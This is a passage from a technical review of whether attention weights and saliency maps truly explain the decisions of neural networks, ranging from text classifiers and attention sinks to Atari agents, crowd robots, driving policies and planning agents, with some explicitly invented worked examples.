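|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

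The learned weights helped the simple network on all four data sets, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the data sets. These results show that the learned weights are useful to another network, but they don't show whether the original network's predictions depended on them.

The adversary's results also partly supported Jain and Wallace. On all four data sets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a model that predicted as well as the original but had quite different attention. They conceded that this "should provide pause" to anyone looking for one true, faithful account in attention weights. They also found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. Their remaining disagreement was largely about the meaning of "explanation". They held that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only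 one, and that plausible explanations have their own uses.

Tutek and Šnajder later questioned the trained adversary too. Having to copy the first model's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. Failing to find very different weights is therefore weaker evidence that none exist.

### Weights that point the wrong way

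The early tests mostly measured how much a word mattered. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation score correctly showed if an input supported or opposed the model's answer. They removed the input with the largest score and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. If the score was positive but the confidence rose, they counted a violation, because the input had been lowering that confidence.

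The test used nine data sets covering text and questions about images, and the results were averaged over three ways of removing an input. The table shows the share of violations on three of the data sets.

| Explanation | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

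The gradient here is the rate at which the answer's score would rise if the weight rose. In the worked example, that rate is each token's push, so attention times gradient is the contribution column. Norm-weighted attention did about as badly as raw attention because neither is ever negative. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers to the models.

The wall in the example would count as a violation, because deleting it raises the score for steering right from 0.466 to 1.193. The wall's own contribution was positive, but its presence reduced the pedestrian's contribution by a larger amount. A violation can therefore mean that a token's contribution was negative, or only that it was positive but smaller than the other tokens' contributions.

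Attention weights don't show whether an obstacle counted for or against the action, which is a serious gap for someone reading them as a map of hazards. A car may speed up despite a van on the left, or because the van is giving way, and the van could have the same large weight in both cases. Liu and colleagues accept that measuring confidence after removing part of the input has its own errors, and they don't conclude that attention is meaningless.

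### Evidence from 2026

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute rested largely on classifiers. Recent work on larger models has found the same gap between attention weight and influence, mostly by studying attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight language models, the first token, which usually receives a great deal of attention, has a value vector only 5% to 30% as long as a typical one.

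Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for attention sinks in ten models that answer questions about images (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*). They defined a sink as an image patch that lies outside the object in the question but receives at least 100 times an equal share of the attention. In four of the models with strong sinks, these patches received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the layer's output.

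The researchers then edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention, and left the queries and values alone. Before the edit, the most heavily weighted patch in these four models almost never lay on the object in question. Afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The accuracy of the answers changed by at most three percentage points, even though a picture of the weights would have suggested that the model was looking at the wrong thing before the edit and the right thing after it.

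Most of the attention that the sinks lost went to a sink in the text. Zhang and colleagues also tried forcing this attention onto the image, which raised the weight on the object by up to 2.6 times but did not improve accuracy.

Google's Gemma-4 models were an exception. Their sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers, so the models did use them. A heat map would look much the same whether or not a model used its sinks, so researchers have to check the value vectors to distinguish a patch that carries information from one that only absorbs weight.

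Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that even sinks with small values serve a function, because weight on a sink reduces the influence of everything else. In the worked example, the weight on the wall reduces the pedestrian's influence in the same way, but to a smaller degree.

Some recent results support attention as an explanation. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts irregularly timed hospital measurements. Setting the three largest weights to zero and rescaling the rest raised the model's squared error by 0.0417, while doing the same to the smallest weights had almost no effect. The paper takes this as evidence that the weights are faithful. But the deletion formula shows that removing a tiny weight changes little whatever the token contains, so the test partly guarantees this contrast. A comparison with rankings by gradient or contribution, like Serrano and Smith's, would be a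 stricter test.

### What carries over to a small policy

The arithmetic of the worked example applies to any network with softmax attention. The policy for a crowd robot or a simulated car multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, just as a language model does. Softmax makes those weights positive, so they don't show the direction of an obstacle's effect. Researchers who have the policy's parameters can nearly always extract the value vectors with little extra work, but the drone, crowd and driving studies described so far plotted only the attention weights.

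The weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found are less likely to carry over in full to Leurent and Mercat's intersection car. Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks mixed all the words before applying attention, whereas the car's network receives each vehicle as a separate input. This makes it closer to the simple network in which attention agreed much better with gradients. That gives some reason for optimism about ego-attention, though nobody in these studies ran the comparison on a driving policy. The crowd robot with local maps and the drones with image cells fall somewhere between the recurrent and simple networks.

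Alternative weights are easier to find when there are more tokens and fewer outputs. Suppose a policy has one head, five tokens and three action values, and the layers after attention are roughly linear. The five weights must add up to 1, so only four can vary freely, and keeping the three action values fixed leaves one degree of freedom. The two-way classifier with 179 words has 177. The policy has more freedom if only its choice of action has to stay the same, and a drone with 100 image cells has many degrees of freedom, like the classifier.

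The sinks that Zhang and colleagues found seem to depend on the language model. Two of their models share an image encoder but use different language models, and sinks held 2% of the attention within the image in one and 24% in the other. Their definition rules out a sink in a scene with five pedestrians, because even a weight of 1 is only five times an equal share, which is too little to qualify. A milder form could still occur in any policy that must assign all its attention weight even when the road is clear.

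In navigation, a test that checks only whether the current decision changes can also miss an obstacle's influence. A text classifier decides once, but a robot may act several times a second. Deleting a pedestrian from the input might lower the chosen action's score without changing the choice. Half a second later, with the robot in a slightly different place, the lower score could be enough to change the turn.

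## How can a reading of attention be tested?

An explanation based on an attention map can be tested once someone predicts what should happen if part of the scene changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, made such predictions for agents that play Atari video games. Their agents had no attention layers and their maps were saliency maps, but researchers had been interpreting both kinds of map in much the same way.

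### Three tests for 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent. These papers made 46 such claims. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with a further experiment. Nine of the claims were based on attention layers, and nobody had tested any of those.

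In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, researchers wrote that the agent "correctly ignores" some distant cars and focuses on "much more dangerous" ones. They did not test this claim, but they could have moved the distant cars and checked whether the agent's choices stayed the same. Other claims are hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would show this to be false.

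One of the three tested claims comes from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. To test this, they put an extra pellet right beside a familiar path. The agent went past without eating it. If it had eaten the pellet, that would have counted against their explanation.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the form "certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour". For a robot moving through a crowd, this might be "the crossing pedestrian has the largest weight, so the robot has learned to detect people who will block its path, which makes it turn behind them". Each of the three parts can be wrong separately.

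They also distinguish interventions by what these change. The drone examples in this table are invented.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Blurring a patch of the depth image |
| Semantics-preserving | The scene, but not the concept under test | Mirroring the corridor, the pillar and the drone's position |
| Fat-hand | The concept under test, along with other things by accident | Moving a pillar so that it also hides the exit |

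Most saliency maps come from distorting an image, which can create images that no real scene would produce. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of the games in which they could set the position of every object, and the game then drew the resulting image.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a narrow tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at it. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways and expected the brightness to move with them. The brightness weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

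So brightness was not a reliable sign of a tunnel. The test doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured the attention map and not where the paddle sent the ball. An agent that had learned to use tunnels on only one side of the screen could have given the same result.

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, showing random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died early, so it did depend on the display, as the map suggested. But the saliency of the display hardly changed, and its changes were only weakly correlated with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27 for maps made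 by masking objects), so the map did not show when relying on the display would get the agent killed.

Amidar also has enemies to avoid. Watching the agent play gave the researchers the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient. They tested this over 1,000 frames, using the maps made by masking objects. The correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther themselves, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

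In the recorded frames, nearer enemies were a little brighter on the blurring maps, with all five correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so the researchers' report that these maps showed no correlation either is too strong. The tendency mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.13. It may have come from something that tends to go with nearness, such as the part of the maze the player is in. The same could be true of the correlation between attention and risk that Benabdelouahad and colleagues found in simulated cars, since nobody moved the other vehicles.

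### Removing small attention weights

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues intervened directly on attention weights. Their Atari agent has four attention heads over a grid of 27 × 20 cells. The queries come from the agent's memory rather than the image, so the mechanism is closer to cross-attention than to self-attention.

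One experiment changed a trained agent by setting every attention weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1. Each game was run 15 times with this change and 15 times without it.

| Game | Score with small weights removed, relative to the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

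Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade up to this threshold, and that people can therefore rely on the attention map to see what information the agent uses. But 15 runs can't rule out a moderate loss. In Breakout, a true score of 66% of normal would be within two of the stated uncertainties.

The result does support the interpretation that the agent needs little from the dark regions of the map, but how strongly depends on how much weight the researchers removed. If one of the 540 cells had a weight of 0.10 and the others shared the remaining 0.90 equally, each of the others would fall below the threshold, and the change would remove 90% of the weight. In a head with nearly all its weight on a few cells, the change might remove only 1%, and the agent would probably play as before whatever the removed cells contained. Mott and colleagues found both concentrated and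 spread-out heads.

The test provides much less evidence about single objects. If the player, two enemies and the score display are all above the threshold, all four keep their weights, even though any of them could be irrelevant to the next move. A dark region can also contribute through a bright cell, because the network mixes neighbouring parts of the image before it applies attention.

To test the effect of a single object, Mott and colleagues inserted a fish into the image in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent's attention went to the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot could not destroy it, so the agent turned back and fired again. Adding the fish changed the agent's behaviour, which is good evidence that the agent uses information about fish. It is weaker evidence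 about attention weights, because an agent with no attention layer might also have shot at the fish.

An attention map can be tested by blurring small parts of a frame and comparing the effects on the agent with the map. In a test on Ms. Pac-Man, the two matched well. One attention head highlighted regions that affected the choice of action, while another highlighted regions that affected the agent's estimate of future reward. A ghost could therefore be bright on an attention map because it lowers the expected reward, without influencing the next move.

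### Recolouring the bricks

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test that connects an attention map to behaviour more firmly. Its "attention" is a saliency measure, calculated by tracing the network's output back through the layers and dividing the credit among the inputs at each step. The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO.

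The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control is evidence against the explanation that DQN agents fail whenever anything on the screen looks new.

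The comparison still has few independent cases. DQN and QR-DQN are closely related, and both learn from a store of past experience, which A2C and PPO do not use. Something else about that way of learning could make agents sensitive to brick colour. The test also changes only colour, so an A2C agent might depend heavily on where the bricks are and still be unaffected when they turn green.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents on versions of Pong with one or two balls and different rewards. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of two balls. The agents went more often for the ball with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Saliency predicted preference well, but the agents had probably learned from the reward both to value that ball and to respond to it, so the match doesn't show that one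 caused the other.

### What moves attention and what attention changes

Yang and colleagues tested whether motion affects attention by changing their robot's direction and watching its attention move between two pillars. To test whether attention affects motion, one could keep the image, velocity and goal fixed, replace the robot's attention weights with those recorded during a left turn, and see whether its velocity command changes. If it doesn't, the difference between the two sets of weights has no effect on steering at that moment.

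| Test | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, pillars | Direction of motion | Attention weights |
| Atrey and colleagues, enemies | Positions of enemies | Saliency |
| Atrey and colleagues, score display | Displayed number | Saliency and reward |
| Mott and colleagues, fish | Objects in the image | Attention weights and actions |
| *Attention Trajectories*, bricks | Colour of bricks | Game score |
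| Mott and colleagues, small weights | Attention weights | Game score |

Only the last of these tests changes attention and measures behaviour. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, ran a similar test on a crowd robot trained by DRL. One of its two attention layers ignores any pedestrian whose score is more than one standard deviation below the average. The recorded weights were highest for pedestrians ahead of the robot, which looks sensible. But when the researchers switched off the selection step in the trained robot, its success rate fell by 0.4 percentage points at each of three crowd sizes (from 93.4% to 93.0%, 89.2% to 88.8%, and 78.8% to 78.4%).

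So ignoring the low-scoring pedestrians made almost no difference. This is unsurprising, since they would have had small weights anyway. The second attention layer also keeps everyone in crowds of up to ten, and the network averages the outputs of the two layers, so pedestrians the first layer ignored still influenced the robot. The experiment was not much of a test of the large weights. Giving every pedestrian an equal weight in both layers would test them.

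### Drones without attention layers

Saliency studies of drones have one advantage over readings of attention, because their maps measure some relation between the input and the network's output. But researchers still have to guess which property of a bright region affects that output.

*Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* describes simulated drones that see only optic flow, the apparent motion of the surroundings across the camera's view. The researchers trained four agents separately and computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the network's decision. They gave all four agents the same input, recorded from one agent's flights, so differences in flying could not affect the comparison. In all four, the near edges of obstacles contributed most.

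This is decent evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one network. The researchers suggest that the agents move away from strong optic flow and give extra importance to its sudden changes at edges. They did not test this by altering the scene. They also used absolute values, so their results don't show whether an edge pushed the drone left or right. One could smooth the optic flow at the edge of a nearby column, then smooth an equally large area inside the column, and compare the changes in acceleration. If the explanation is right, smoothing the edge should change the acceleration more.

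*CMRL* uses Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from the gradients at a convolutional layer. Its drone showed brighter responses than a rival called MAVRL to small obstacles and to the outlines of large ones. The researchers note that this fits their drone's higher success rate among obstacles 1 to 5 centimetres wide, where it succeeded in 77% of flights and MAVRL in 30%.

However, they had trained the drone's image encoder to reproduce depth images with thickened obstacle outlines. The outlines might be bright because of that training, whether or not the drone steers by them. The obvious check is to erase a thin pole from both drones' depth images and compare how much each drone's commanded acceleration changes. The change should be larger for their drone.

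### A removal test for a crowd robot

Suppose a robot with continuous steering faces five pedestrians. A researcher records the attention weights at one moment, then removes each pedestrian in turn from the input and measures how many degrees the chosen direction changes. As a null baseline, the researcher ranks the pedestrians from nearest to farthest.

| Pedestrian | Attention weight | Attention rank | Distance rank | Turn when removed | Rank by turn |
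|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 2° | 3 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 25° | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | 10° | 2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 1° | 4 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0° | 5 |

The squared differences in rank between attention and the turns add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/(5 × 24) = 0.7. For the distance rule, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.9. The distances were therefore a better guide than the attention weights to which pedestrians affected the robot's direction, even though a correlation of 0.7 looks like support for the attention picture.

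The correlation counts all ranks equally, so it also does not show the worst mistake. The pedestrian with the largest attention weight changes the direction by only 2 degrees, while the nearest one changes it by 25.

If ordinary sensor noise changes the direction by up to 3 degrees, the turns of 2, 1 and 0 degrees should count as ties. The correlation then falls to 0.34 for attention and 0.67 for distance. Most of the apparent agreement came from the order of three people who had no detectable effect on the direction.

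One scene with five people is too little evidence, because a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The researcher should repeat the test at many moments in many runs, subtract the distance rule's correlation from attention's each time, and average the differences within each run before comparing runs. If attention's correlation is consistently higher, the next baseline to try is a rule that gives the most weight to whoever will soon be nearest. Chen and colleagues' crowd robot seemed to follow that rule in the one frame they showed.

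The distance rule could do better in this test even if the robot depends on its attention layer. Removing a pedestrian takes away that person's value vector and also raises everyone else's weight, as in the earlier example with a wall, a pedestrian and a gap. To test the weights alone, the researcher could keep all five people and swap the weights of pedestrians 1 and 2. If the robot's direction stays the same, it doesn't depend at that moment on which of the two has the larger weight.

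The tests of small weights would reveal very little about this scene. Mott and colleagues' threshold would be 0.04, a tenth of 0.40, so it would remove no pedestrians. The selection rule in Malmir and colleagues' robot would remove only pedestrian 5.

For some robots, the turn is too coarse a measure. Chen and colleagues' robot chooses among 16 directions, 22.5 degrees apart, so removing a person will often leave its choice unchanged. For a robot like that, the researcher could record how the estimated values of all the candidate velocities change.

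### Removing objects from 80,000 driving scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) ran a large-scale removal test in *Attention Is Not Relevance*. Their simulated car uses PlanT 2.0, a network with eight attention layers of eight heads each. The network learned by imitating a rule-based driver, not through DRL, so the results may not fully apply to agents trained on rewards.

Renz, Chitta and Mercea (2022) reported that the original version of *PlanT* can focus on the most relevant object even when it is far away, which would be a case of attention outperforming a rule based on distance. But as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out, this test was indirect. The researchers showed a rule-based driver only the object with the most attention and measured how well that driver avoided collisions. The object another driver needs to see may not be the one PlanT's own plan depends on.

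Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed every object in turn from more than 80,000 scenes and measured the change in the car's planned speed and path. They first needed to know how much the plan varies for no good reason, because PlanT 2.0 can give a different plan when the same objects are merely listed in a different order. In 99% of such cases, the speed changed by no more than 2 metres per second and the path by no more than 1.5 metres on average. They used these limits to define an object's relevance:

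R = max(change in speed / 2.0, change in path / 1.5)

An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. If removing a slow car raises the planned speed by 4 metres per second and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is 2. If removing a cyclist changes the speed by 1 metre per second and the path by 0.9 metres, R is 0.6, so the cyclist counts as irrelevant.

The researchers ranked objects by attention weight, looked for the first large drop from one weight to the next, and counted every object above it as relevant. In the invented crowd, the first weight is 1.33 times the second, and the second is twice the third. If a large drop means a ratio of at least 1.8, this method selects pedestrians 1 and 2. With a noise limit of 3 degrees, the pedestrians who matter are 2 and 3, so the method correctly selects pedestrian 2, wrongly selects pedestrian 1, and misses pedestrian 3.

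In the driving scenes, no version of the method found all the relevant objects. Requiring a larger drop reduced false alarms but increased the number of relevant objects missed. Weights from the last layer did worst, behind both attention rollout and a simple sum over all layers and heads. Attention worked well on straight, single-lane roads but was less accurate on multi-lane roads and at intersections.

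This is the best direct evidence so far that attention is an unreliable guide to which objects affect a driving plan. On simple roads, the car ahead is usually both the nearest object and the only one that matters, so a distance rule would probably do well too, which makes attention's success there less impressive. Some of the false alarms may not be errors, because the noise limit of 2 metres per second is high. A cyclist who makes the car slow down by 1.5 metres per second has a real effect, but this test counts it as none.

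### Scenes that could not happen

An intervention can mislead if it creates a scene unlike anything in training, since the network may react to the scene's strangeness. Depth images make this hard to avoid. If someone erases a pillar by setting its pixels to zero, the drone receives an image of something touching the camera. If they set the pixels to the maximum distance instead, the wall behind the pillar appears to have a pillar-shaped hole.

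Removing a person from a list is cleaner, but it can leave traces of them. In the version of Chen and colleagues' robot with local maps, the deleted person would remain in other people's maps unless the researcher recomputed those maps. The other people may also still be stepping aside for the person who was removed.

Moving a pedestrian slightly is often safer than removing one, because the altered input is more like what the network saw in training. Malmir and colleagues added random errors to the observed positions of pedestrians during training, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so a shift of 10 centimetres stays within what their network has seen. The researcher would also have to update the distance and time to collision, which that robot receives as separate numbers. A small shift tests only whether the robot responds to a person's exact position, while removal tests whether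 the person's presence matters. If removal, a small shift and a change of speed all point to the same pedestrian, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one edit.

### Effects that come later

Removing pedestrian 4 from the invented scene changed the robot's direction by only 1 degree. Suppose this person is far away but walking towards the robot's path. Two seconds later, the robot might turn by 20 degrees to avoid them, and a test at the first moment would not detect that effect.

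A researcher can catch such effects by copying the simulation at the chosen moment and continuing it both with and without the pedestrian, then comparing the robot's path, its smallest distance to anyone and its arrival time. A third copy, with the pedestrian present but different sensor noise, shows how much two runs differ because of noise alone.

Longer runs are harder to interpret because people may react when the robot takes a different path, and their reactions change its path again. After ten seconds, the difference between the runs includes the effects of these reactions as well as the robot's first change of path. Scores over whole episodes are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Amidar agent died early when the score display changed, which shows that it depended on the display but not which decisions went wrong.

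Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which carry information from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues' robot is recurrent. If a researcher erased a pillar from only the current depth image, the robot might still steer around the pillar because it remembered seeing it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the pillar was irrelevant. The researcher would also have to erase the pillar from every earlier image in the run.

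## Can attention show that an agent reasons?

Researchers who say that a navigation agent reasons about hazards may mean different things. The weakest claim is that the agent responds to a hazard. A stronger claim is that it selects among hazards, so that the situation determines which one affects its action. Researchers may also mean that the agent combines relations between objects, so that the effect of one object depends on another. The strongest claim is that it looks ahead, choosing an action because of what would follow.

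| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Responds | A robot slows down for a pedestrian | The action changes when only the pedestrian changes |
| Selects | It turns for someone crossing its path and ignores a nearer person walking away | Removing the person who is crossing changes the action more, and the order reverses if the two people swap movements |
| Combines relations | It avoids an enemy unless it has a sword | The enemy's effect on the action depends on the sword, even in arrangements that never occurred in training |
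| Looks ahead | It takes the long way round because the short way is blocked further on | Its internal state contains later steps of the route, and changing those steps changes the action now |

All the evidence in the last column involves changing something, so a picture of attention weights can't establish even the weakest claim by itself.

The enemy and the sword come from a game in Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020), in *Relational-Grid-World*. An enemy costs the agent 1 point unless it has already visited a sword. Suppose a researcher records how often an agent takes a short route, with these invented results:

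| | No enemy on the route | Enemy on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sword | 95% | 10% |
| With the sword | 95% | 90% |

The enemy lowers the figure by 85 percentage points without the sword and by 5 with it. An agent that responded only to enemies would show the same drop in both rows, so the difference of 80 points is evidence that this agent combines information about the enemy and the sword. An agent with foresight would fetch the sword because an enemy was waiting further along. The difference isn't evidence of that, because the rule "ignore enemies once you have the sword" would give the same numbers.

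Kucuksubasi and Surer trained an agent with self-attention on this game and saw dense attention among the agent, the exit, the sword and a pit. They say this is because these objects affect the reward most. The enemy is missing from their list, although it carries the same penalty as the pit and they designed the game around its link with the sword. They did not change any weights to see what the agent would do.

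### Keys, locks and a gem

The best case for attention as reasoning comes from Box-World, a puzzle game by Zambaldi and colleagues. The collision-avoiding drone later used their network design. In the game, the agent moves around a room of 12 × 12 pixels, picking up keys and opening boxes. A locked box is two neighbouring pixels. The colour of the right pixel shows which key opens the box, and the left pixel shows what is inside, usually another key. Each key works only once. The agent earns 1 point for each correct box it opens and 10 for the gem at the end. If it opens a wrong box, it loses 1 point and the level ends.

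Suppose the agent holds a red key that fits two boxes. One contains a blue key, which opens the box with the gem, and the other contains a green key, which opens nothing. The agent has to consider what the blue and green keys would open, because matching the red key to a lock does not distinguish the two boxes.

Stacked attention blocks could do this step by step. In one block, the blue key's token can gather information from the lock that the key fits, including that a gem lies beside that lock. In the next block, the token of the red lock beside the blue key can gather this from the blue key's updated token. Each extra block lets information travel about one link further along the chain.

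The training results fit this account. When wrong branches were one box long, a single block was enough for top performance, but branches of three boxes required more blocks. The blocks share learned parameters, so adding one gives the network more steps of computation without making it larger. Extra steps could also help in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Agents with attention solved more than 98% of the training levels, which needed up to four boxes. Agents with convolutional layers instead solved less than 75%. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both kinds on new levels without further training:

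| Test | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 boxes to open | Over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes to open | Over 88% | 0% |
| New combinations of key and lock | 97% | 13% |

The new combinations are a hard test because they had appeared in training only on wrong branches, where opening the box always lost the agent a point. An agent that memorised pairs of colours would have learned to avoid them, which may be why the agents without attention did so badly. The 97% is good evidence that the agents with attention had learned a general relation between keys and locks.

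The long levels don't necessarily require looking ten boxes ahead. At each fork, the agent can rule out a wrong branch by following it to its dead end, which was at most three boxes away in training. If wrong branches are only one box long, the agent only needs to choose a box whose key fits another lock. Zambaldi and colleagues also point out that in a version of the game where each key fits only one box, an agent can succeed by always opening the matching lock. The results strongly support the claim that the agent combines relations, but they don't show that it looks more than a few steps ahead.

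The advantage was also much smaller in another game. On seven short tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II, Zambaldi and colleagues write that the agent with attention did at least as well as the one without it on every task, but their table shows it scoring lower on one, 4,906 against 5,055. When they tested agents trained with two soldiers on levels with five, the results varied too much between training runs to show a clear benefit.

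### Did the attention pattern solve the puzzle?

The attention weights in Box-World look much as one would hope. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent, which might help the agent judge distances.

A key has the same colour as its lock, so the first pattern could have been simple colour matching. Zambaldi and colleagues checked this by changing the input so that keys no longer looked like their locks and the network had to learn which went together. Keys and the locks they opened still attended to each other. Because this check could have failed, it is better evidence than most attention pictures.

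But the pattern doesn't show how the agent chooses between two boxes that the same key opens. The researchers write that the weights reflect the options available once the agent has a key. In the red key example, both matching locks are options, and the hard part is knowing which one leads to the gem.

No one showed that the pattern caused the solutions, either. Like the drone's designers, the researchers compared agents with and without attention layers but never altered the attention weights. One test would be to set the weight between a key and the correct lock to zero in a trained agent and see whether the agent opens a wrong box more often. If it did, and if zeroing other weights of similar size had little effect, the pattern would be part of the explanation.

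### A policy that could have computed shortest paths

An attention layer that can plan may end up doing something simpler. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, studied policies that steer simulated agents to any chosen goal in a maze. In one design, the network receives one token for each of 256 landmarks. Each token includes the landmark's distance to the goal, and the query comes from the agent's current state.

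With d(aᵢ, s) for the distance between landmark i and the agent, and d(aᵢ, g) for the distance between the landmark and the goal, the shortest route through a landmark has length

minᵢ [ d(aᵢ, s) + d(aᵢ, g) ]

The attention layer could in principle find this landmark. The query can encode the agent's position, so the network could learn to score each landmark as minus the total length of the route through it. The softmax would then give the most weight to the landmark on the shortest route. The invented example below compares this network with one that scores landmarks only by their distance to the goal.

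| Landmark | Distance from agent | Distance to goal | Total | Weight if scored by total | Weight if scored by distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

Sakib and colleagues recorded the attention weights of two separately trained networks for 4,096 pairs of positions and goals. "Chance" here means an equal share of the attention, or 1/256.

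| Measurement | One network | The other network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the landmark with the shortest route | 1.59 × chance | 1.43 × chance |
| Weight on the landmark nearest the goal | 2.52 × chance | 1.85 × chance |
| Length of the route through the most heavily weighted landmark | 9.0 cells | 11.8 cells |

The researchers concluded that the policy attends to the region around the goal and does not compute shortest paths through the landmarks. The top row on its own looks like evidence of route planning, but the rule in the row below predicts the attention better. That rule always picks the landmark nearest the goal, regardless of where the agent is, so it can't be computing a route.

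Ties could have made the top row misleading, since several landmarks may lie on equally short routes and the network might favour a different one from the researchers' choice. Ties don't affect the route lengths, which averaged 5.4 cells with the best landmarks and 11.3 with random ones. By this measure, one network did only somewhat better than random and the other did no better.

The evidence that the policy attends to the goal region is weaker. Even at 2.52 times chance, the region receives only about 1% of the attention. A detour through a landmark adds at most twice the landmark's distance from the goal, so the most heavily weighted landmark must have been at least 1.8 cells from the goal on average in one network and 3.2 in the other. It would be safer to say that the policy attends slightly more to landmarks near the goal than to others. The test also covers only the attention layer,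 so the network could still do some planning elsewhere.

Attention did raise the success rate in a large maze, by 23 percentage points over a network that simply joined the two inputs. But when the network also received a detailed code for the agent's position, attention added only 9 points, which could be due to chance. Sakib and colleagues suggest that attention had helped largely by giving the network a better description of the agent's position. An attention layer can therefore make an agent more successful without doing the reasoning that its design allows. This applies to the comparison in Box-World too.

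### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some trained agents look ahead, and one of the clearest cases has no attention layers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network with no built-in model of the game to plan with.

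Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They decided against saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective.

The researchers began with probes, simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became more accurate even though the agent had not moved.

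A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Where's the Plan?*, a study of language models, separates the two cases.

This 2026 paper uses "planning-compatible representations" for what a probe can detect and "causally active planning sites" for places where changing the internal values changes the output. Of the models studied, only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active site at the line break the researchers examined.

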